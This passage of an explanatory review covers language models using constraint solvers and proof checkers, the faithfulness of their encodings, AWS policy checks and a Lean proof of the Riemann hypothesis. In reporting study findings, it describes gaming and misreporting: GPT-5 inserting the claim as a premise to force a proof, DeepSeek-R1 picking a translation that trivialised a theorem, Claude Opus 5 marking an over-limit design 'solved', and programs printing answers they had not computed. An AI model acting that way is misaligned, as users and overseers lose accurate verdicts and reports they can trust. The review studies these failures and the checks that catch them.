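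Training can reduce the imbalance without removing it. *Infeasibility Aware Large Language Models for Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) trained a model to detect infeasibility and tested it on three-coloring problems unlike those in its training data. The model was right about 94.4% of the satisfiable problems and 81.6% of the unsatisfiable ones.

Some newer models score higher on SATBench. Sun and Meel (2026) report in *SAT-RL* that Claude Sonnet 5 got 93.0% of a 525-puzzle test set right and GPT-5.6 Luna 92.0%, while the older Claude Haiku 4.5 got 56.0%. These overall scores don't show whether the remaining mistakes are mostly impossible puzzles judged solvable or solvable puzzles judged impossible. They also combine easy and hard puzzles. In 2025, o4-mini scored 89.4% overall but got 35% of the hard impossible puzzles wrong.

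Sun and Meel also trained a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, to use solvers, rewarding it for encodings equivalent to the formula behind each puzzle. It reached 97.2%. When they removed that reward, 91.2% of the verdicts were still right, but only 80.6% of the encodings were equivalent to the formula. At least one in nine right verdicts therefore came without a faithful encoding, much as in VeriTrans.

The newest models can be very good at rejecting impossible requests. In *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits*, Yang and Wang (2026) asked models for engineering calculations on steel beams and spinning disks. In some designs, the load would collapse the beam or the speed would burst the disk, but Yang and Wang didn't tell the models that a design might be impossible. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1-Sol rejected all 70 impossible designs and GPT-6-Astra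 rejected 69, even though some were only 0.01% beyond the limit. None of the three rejected any of the 70 possible designs.

Other models did much worse, although they could calculate the limits. Claude Opus 5 rejected only one of 20 impossible beams in the main test. In some replies, it stated that the load exceeded the limit and still marked the problem as "solved". On a new set of 40 impossible designs, it accepted 21 when asked for a full answer with a single status, but rejected all 40 when asked only whether the load or speed was possible. It did not reject any possible designs in either case. Asking about feasibility separately from the solution is therefore better.

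Each of these designs has a single limit that the model can calculate and compare with the load or speed. In a constraint puzzle such as a roster, showing that no solution exists may mean ruling out a vast number of combinations, so a model that rejects every overloaded beam could still miss an impossible roster.

Prompts that encourage models to reject impossible problems can also reduce their accuracy on valid ones. In their earlier study, *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem* (2026), Yang and Wang retested four models after giving them the option of calling a problem "flawed" and asking them to explain the defect. Three models rejected significantly more impossible problems, but three also solved fewer valid ones. The instruction in Sarkar's core message might similarly make a model more likely to leave a wrong encoding unchanged. It didn't reduce gemma's accuracy,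 but DeepSeek's results on the solvable problems would be a better test, because DeepSeek was the model whose behavior the message changed.

A language model's attempt to solve the problem directly is more useful than its opinion on whether a solution exists. Suppose Z3 returns `unsat` for the speaker puzzle with the invented clue, and a language model that sees only the text proposes the order Ana, Cho, Ben. The user can check that order against the two clues in seconds. If it satisfies both, the verdict was wrong, and the user can find the mistake, `ben == 2`, by evaluating each line of the encoding on that order. If it breaks a clue, the user has learned nothing about the verdict and still has to compare the core with the text.

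## When is it worth delegating to a solver, and what must still be trusted?

If a language model can find the right order from the text alone, the user may not need a solver. Solvers clearly raised accuracy in the 2023 studies, but newer models often do as well or better by answering directly. The case for a solver now depends more on what the user can check and on whether the system declines to answer when it should.

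### Accuracy with and without a solver

In their planning study, Amonkar and colleagues tested six models on four sets of problems: meeting times, trips, visits to friends and zebra puzzles. In most of the 24 combinations of model and problem set, the model scored higher when it answered directly than when it wrote a program to find the answer. The abstract gives the number as 15, but the breakdown in the text adds up to 16, with 12 of the 16 combinations for reasoning models and four of the eight for other models.

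The solver route's accuracy fell steeply on larger problems. In 10 of 12 combinations, programs solved the most constrained fifth of the problems less than half as often as the least constrained fifth. Many researchers had expected the solver route to do better on large problems, because the encoding grows only about as fast as the text, while the number of possible plans grows exponentially. Accuracy probably fell in part because each extra constraint is another chance to make a mistake. A model that encodes each constraint correctly 98% of the time, with independent errors, gets all of them right in 82% of problems with 10 constraints but only 36% of problems with 50.

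Sarkar found a similar gap on his 77 problems. With chain-of-thought prompting, gemma4:31b solved or correctly rejected 98.7% of them. The solver route with repair reached 89.6%, and all its failures were in duty scheduling. The only chain-of-thought failure was a 90-point coloring problem in which the model gave two connected points the same color.

Anyone can detect that mistake by checking the coloring, whether a solver or a language model produced it. A user who wants a schedule can therefore ask a model directly and check the result. A solver adds more when the claim is that no schedule exists, that a schedule is the cheapest, or that a conclusion follows. A language model can support such a claim only with a prose argument, whereas a solver can supply a proof, though only for the encoding it received.

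### How much worse is a wrong answer than none?

A system that sometimes declines to answer can be worth using even if it gets fewer answers right. Ni and colleagues tested Draft-and-Prune with three newer models on law-school questions. The method discards encodings that don't support exactly one answer option. They made ten attempts at each question with the solver, and one when the models answered directly.

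The shares of wrong and missing answers follow from their published figures. Let W be the cost of a wrong answer and M the cost of a missing one. For Kimi-K2.5, the average cost per 100 questions is 4.35W for direct reasoning and 3.70W + 0.87M for the solver route. The solver route is cheaper when 0.65W > 0.87M, which means that a wrong answer has to cost more than about 1.3 times as much as a missing one. The last column gives this break-even ratio, W/M, for all three models:

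| Model | Direct: wrong | Solver: wrong | Solver: no answer | Break-even ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4-plus | 50.87% | 13.04% | 6.96% | 0.18 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 16.96% | 5.69% | 0.48% | 0.04 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 4.35% | 3.70% | 0.87% | 1.3 |

For the two weaker models, using the solver is better almost regardless of how a user weighs wrong answers against blanks. For Kimi, the choice depends on the user. A student practicing for the exam might prefer a guess to a blank, while a lawyer would probably prefer the blank.

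Kimi's margin is tiny, however. On 230 questions, it scored 95.65% with direct reasoning (10 wrong answers) and 95.43% with the solver (an average of about 8.5 wrong answers and two blanks). Even a flawless system would score only about 96%, because of the nine faulty questions mentioned earlier. Most of Kimi's "errors" on either route could therefore be correct answers to mislabeled questions, and the test can't show which route is better for a model this strong.

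The comparison also leaves out two factors that favor direct reasoning. The first is the number of tokens the extra attempts use. With GPT-4o, one attempt took about 6,300 tokens with the solver and 2,000 with chain-of-thought, so ten solver attempts would use about 31 times as many tokens as one direct answer. The second is that a model without a solver can also decline to answer, for example by answering only when several attempts agree. Ni and colleagues didn't give Kimi's direct route that option.

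In Sarkar's test, the break-even ratio is much higher. Chain-of-thought failed once and the solver route failed eight times. Even if all eight failures were missing answers, a wrong answer would have to be more than eight times as bad as a missing one for the solver route to be the better choice.

### What the user still has to trust

With a solver, the user no longer has to trust the language model's search. What remains depends on the reply:

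| Reply | Trust in the encoding | Trust in the solver |
|---|---|---|
| "This order is valid" | None, if someone checks the order against the text | None |
| "No valid order exists" | Every constraint used in the proof must follow from the text | The solver, or a proof checker |
| "This order is the best" | It must not exclude a better order, and must state the goal correctly | The solver, or a proof checker |
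| "The claim follows" | Every premise used must follow from the text, and the claim's translation must be right | The solver, or a proof checker |
| "The claim does not follow" | Only the claim's translation, if someone checks the countermodel | None |

The encoding is the hardest of these to verify, and the solver's verdict is little help in checking it. In *Beyond Solver Verdicts*, Singh, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) compared each of 950 encodings written by language models with a reference encoding. Of these, 260 produced the same verdict as the reference but weren't logically equivalent to it, so a test that checks only the verdict would miss them.

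Singh and colleagues trained a language model to judge encodings from the problem text. It scores an equivalent encoding higher than a non-equivalent one about 96% of the time. That is useful for choosing what to review, but a user who relies on it has to trust a second language model.

The last step is the wording of the reply. If a language model writes it, the reply can contradict the solver's result. Fixed code avoids this. For questions about whether a claim follows, the program can take the verdicts from the three consistency tests described earlier and choose a sentence:

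```python
def reply(premises, with_claim, with_negation):
    if premises == unsat:
        return "The translated premises contradict each other."
    if unknown in (premises, with_claim, with_negation):
        return "The solver did not settle the question."
    if with_negation == unsat:
        return "The claim follows from the translated premises."
    if with_claim == unsat:
        return "The translated premises rule out the claim."
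    return "The translated premises leave the claim open."
```

The solver has checked only the translated constraints, so it hasn't established that "no valid order exists" for the user's problem. It is accurate to say "no order satisfies these constraints" and then list them, which also lets the user compare them with the text.

### Programs that already contain the answer

All of this assumes that the program states the constraints and leaves the search to the solver. A program for the speaker puzzle could instead just print "Ana, Cho, Ben". The output would be correct, but the solver would have contributed nothing. The o3-mini programs described earlier likewise only printed a finished itinerary.

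In the later version of the planning study, Amonkar and colleagues looked at the reasoning that models wrote before their programs. They labeled 160 examples from DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3. Fewer than half of DeepSeek-R1's examples and fewer than three quarters of Qwen3's were mainly about writing code. In the others, the models tried to solve the problem themselves and sometimes put the finished answer in the program.

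A larger study from November 2026, *Solver-Like Behavior in Large Language Models as Formalizers* (Amonkar, Mohan and colleagues), measured how often this affects the program in 2,000 attempts by DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen3.8-27B. The prompts told the models to leave the solving to the program, but in 85% of the reasoning traces, the models tried out or ruled out values anyway. This took up 24% of all the reasoning tokens.

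Most of that effort was redundant, because the program usually searched for the answer again. Of the 1,791 programs that ran, 163 (9%) took something from the answer in the trace:

- 47 printed an answer they hadn't computed. Forty of these came from GPT-OSS writing Python for the task of meeting friends.
- 88 searched, but with some decisions already fixed. In the speaker puzzle, this would be like adding `ana == 1` because the model had worked out that Ana speaks first.
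- 28 searched in an order chosen to reach the trace's answer.

Fixing a decision in advance does no harm if the model worked it out correctly. If not, the line acts as an invented constraint.

When the answer in the trace was wrong, none of the 19 programs that printed a ready-made answer were correct, compared with 32% of the 84 that searched independently. But 37 of those 84 still produced the same wrong answer as the trace. The model probably misread the problem once and used that reading in both the trace and the program, although the language model that labeled the programs may also have missed some copying.

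Scoring only the output can't detect that a program printed a ready-made answer if the answer is correct, and all 26 programs that did this passed. This doesn't matter for a schedule that the user checks against the text, but a printed "no solution exists" has no proof behind it. A system can guard against this by calling the solver itself and taking the verdict from the solver instead of from the program's output.

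Amonkar and colleagues also tested ways to prevent the behavior. Warnings in the prompt reduced the tokens spent on solving by 23% or 15%, depending on the wording, and almost eliminated GPT-OSS's ready-made answers. Hiding the values worked much better. The model saw placeholders such as "Person1" and "T1" instead of people and times, and the program received the real values only when it ran. This removed 97% of the solving without lowering accuracy, and made it impossible to write the answer into the program. They tested this method with two models on two scheduling tasks, where the values are easy to separate from the rules. With the values hidden, Qwen's reasoning per problem became 54% longer.

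### Do models change the encoding to get a proof?

A model that controls the encoding could also make a claim provable by changing the premises. Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut (2026), in *Do LLMs Game Formalization?*, call this formalization gaming. They count any error that lets a proof succeed when a faithful translation would not have allowed it, whatever the model's reason. They tested GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 on 303 logic problems, 203 of them from FOLIO, with proofs in the language Lean.

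In the first setup, the model wrote the premises, the claim and the proof together. Kim and colleagues sometimes told it to prove that the claim was true and, in a separate run, that it was false. If the premises are consistent and the translation is faithful, at most one proof can succeed. In one version, they also hinted in the prompt that a literal translation might not be enough. The models usually reported failure when they couldn't find a proof. On FOLIO, after Kim and colleagues removed problems with faulty data, both proofs succeeded in at most four cases under any condition.

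They found no evidence of systematic gaming in this setup, but note that their checks could have missed some. The hint may have had an effect, though the numbers are small. Among wrong answers that came with a working proof, another language model judged the translation unfaithful in 35% of cases with the hint (17 cases) and 16% without it (12 cases).

In the second setup, the model first wrote the premises and the claim, then received them back with an instruction to write only the proof. GPT-5 added new premises at this stage in 107 of 909 runs. In 59 of the 105 cases that Kim and colleagues analyzed, the new premise was the conclusion itself. This tended to happen after earlier proof attempts had failed. A program can catch added premises by comparing the premises before and after the proof step.

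DeepSeek-R1 almost never changed its premises in the second step, but its mistakes were already in the first. In one problem, a premise was about winning at a place, and the claim was about winning at an event held there. DeepSeek-R1 translated the premise as if it were about the event, after noting in its reasoning that this reading "would make the theorem trivial". GPT-5 kept the place and the event distinct, couldn't prove the claim, and added the claim as a premise. It then answered "uncertain" despite having a valid proof. Comparing the two steps would reveal GPT-5's added premise but not DeepSeek-R1's mistranslation, which was the same in both.

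### Vetting a policy once and reusing it

Reading every new encoding takes too much work, but some encodings stay the same from one question to the next. An airline's refund rules apply to thousands of customers, so experts can check a formal version once and reuse it for every customer.

Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells a system built on this idea, called Automated Reasoning checks. It tests whether a chatbot's answers agree with a written policy. An, Bayless and colleagues, in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, describe how it works:

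1. Language models translate the policy document into variables and formal rules.
2. People can then vet the rules. They can read them as "if ... then" sentences that fixed templates produce, or test them on examples.
3. When the chatbot answers a customer, several language models separately translate the question and answer into facts and a claim.
4. A solver checks whether the translations agree, and then tests the claim against the rules.

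The result is one of seven categories:

| Result | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Valid | The claim follows from the rules and the customer's facts |
| Invalid | The rules and facts contradict the claim |
| Satisfiable | The claim could be true or false |
| Impossible | The facts contradict the rules, or the rules contradict each other |
| Translation ambiguous | The translations don't agree enough |
| No translations | The policy has no variables for what the text describes |
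| Too complex | The text or its translation exceeds the system's limits |

The first four correspond to the outcomes of the three consistency tests. "Impossible" takes priority over "Valid", so the system can't approve a claim merely because the premises contradict each other.

In an example from An and colleagues, a chatbot told a senior with $35.40 that this was not enough to visit a park in the low season. Two Claude models accepted the answer, but the solver found a countermodel in which the visitor buys $15 of park credit for $9 and pays the rest in cash, for a total of $35.34 with tax. The countermodel is useful because anyone with the price list and a calculator can use it to confirm that the chatbot was wrong.

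In *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025), AWS advertised "up to 99% accuracy" at detecting correct responses. An and colleagues report "soundness" above 99%, which is a different measure. They ran 563 question-and-answer pairs three times each, using policies that nobody had vetted:

| | Answer was correct | Answer was not correct |
|---|---|---|
| System returned "Valid" | 169 | 10 |
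| System returned anything else | 962 | 548 |

They define soundness as the share of all 1,689 decisions that weren't wrong approvals, which is 99.4%. A system that never approved anything would score 100%. Someone who sees "Valid" needs to know how often that result is wrong, which was 10 of 179 cases, or 5.6%. The system also approved only 14.9% of the correct answers. Its accuracy was 42.4%, counting every non-"Valid" result as a rejection.

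Claude Sonnet 4.5, judging the same answers without a solver but with extended reasoning, approved 622 correct answers and 49 wrong ones. The solver-based system made 39 fewer wrong approvals but held back 453 more correct answers. By the same break-even calculation as before, it is the better choice only if a wrong approval does more than about 12 times as much harm as holding back a correct answer. An and colleagues argue that this trade-off suits regulated industries, where a chatbot can revise a rejected answer or pass the question to a person. On policies from six businesses, three rounds of revision raised the share of answers that the system itself judged valid from 9% to 46%.

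Vetting the rules seems to help. For Ryanair's refund policy, the unvetted rules led to 11 correct approvals and two wrong ones. After several person-hours of vetting, they led to 20 correct approvals and no wrong ones. However, some of the test questions had also been used during vetting. Even without that overlap, the sample is so small that 20 approvals without a mistake would be compatible with a true error rate of up to about 14%.

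Reviewers spent much of the vetting deciding what the policy meant. For example, the policy offered refunds for delays of at least five hours without making clear whether passengers who traveled anyway could claim one. It also denied refunds to passengers who missed a flight that operated, but listed exceptions elsewhere. The first translation made the general rule absolute, so the case of a passenger refused boarding by the airline came back as "Impossible". That result led the reviewers to the two conflicting rules.

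The vetted part can still be long. One 274-page document became 1,467 rules and 1,968 variables. Vetting also doesn't cover the translation of each new question, which happens while the customer waits. By default, three translations of the question have to agree. Compared with using a single translation, this reduced wrong approvals from 27 to 10, but also correct approvals from 317 to 169.

The AWS documentation page *Automated Reasoning checks concepts* warns that "Valid" covers only the parts of the text that the system could translate. Its example is a student who claims to be allowed to submit homework late "because I have a fake doctor's note". If the policy has no variable for whether a note is fake, the system may approve the claim. The system lists the untranslated words separately, so a company that shows its staff only the word "Valid" hides that list from them.

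### A short statement with a long proof

In mathematics, people have less to read relative to what a machine can check. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with the company's AI model Claude and written in Lean. The proof is 17 million lines long, too long for anyone to read, but the hypothesis fits in one sentence: every nontrivial zero of the Riemann zeta function has real part 1/2.

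The day after the release, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof as correct on four grounds:

1. The formal statement is right. It was already part of Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, and experts in Lean and number theory had vetted it.
2. The code compiles. Dozens of people confirmed this on their own computers.
3. The code proves that statement and not a similar one. Volunteers put Mathlib's statement in a separate file, and two independent tools confirmed that the theorem in Alpöge's library matches it exactly.
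4. The proof is valid. Several proof checkers accepted it, including some that other people had written in different programming languages.

Only the first of these requires human judgment about meaning, and programs can do the rest. A bug in one checker would matter only if the others missed the same fault.

The third check and a related test of the axioms would also catch what GPT-5 did in Kim and colleagues' second setup. Someone could "prove" the Riemann hypothesis in one line by declaring it an axiom. Sutherland therefore had Lean list every axiom that the main theorems depend on (*Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). There are three, all standard in Lean. He also confirmed that the Mathlib files were identical to the official ones, which rules out a changed definition of the zeta function.

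The Riemann hypothesis, like "no valid order exists", is a universal claim, so no single example can prove it. People could trust a formal proof of it because the formal statement is short, wasn't written for that proof, and has been read by many experts. A refund policy meets these conditions only partly, because its formal version is much longer and has fewer readers, and each customer's question needs a new formal translation.

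A one-off roster meets none of these conditions. Its encoding is about as long as the request, a language model has just written it, and nobody has read it. After an `unsat` verdict, the manager therefore still has to compare the unsatisfiable core with what the hospital requires.
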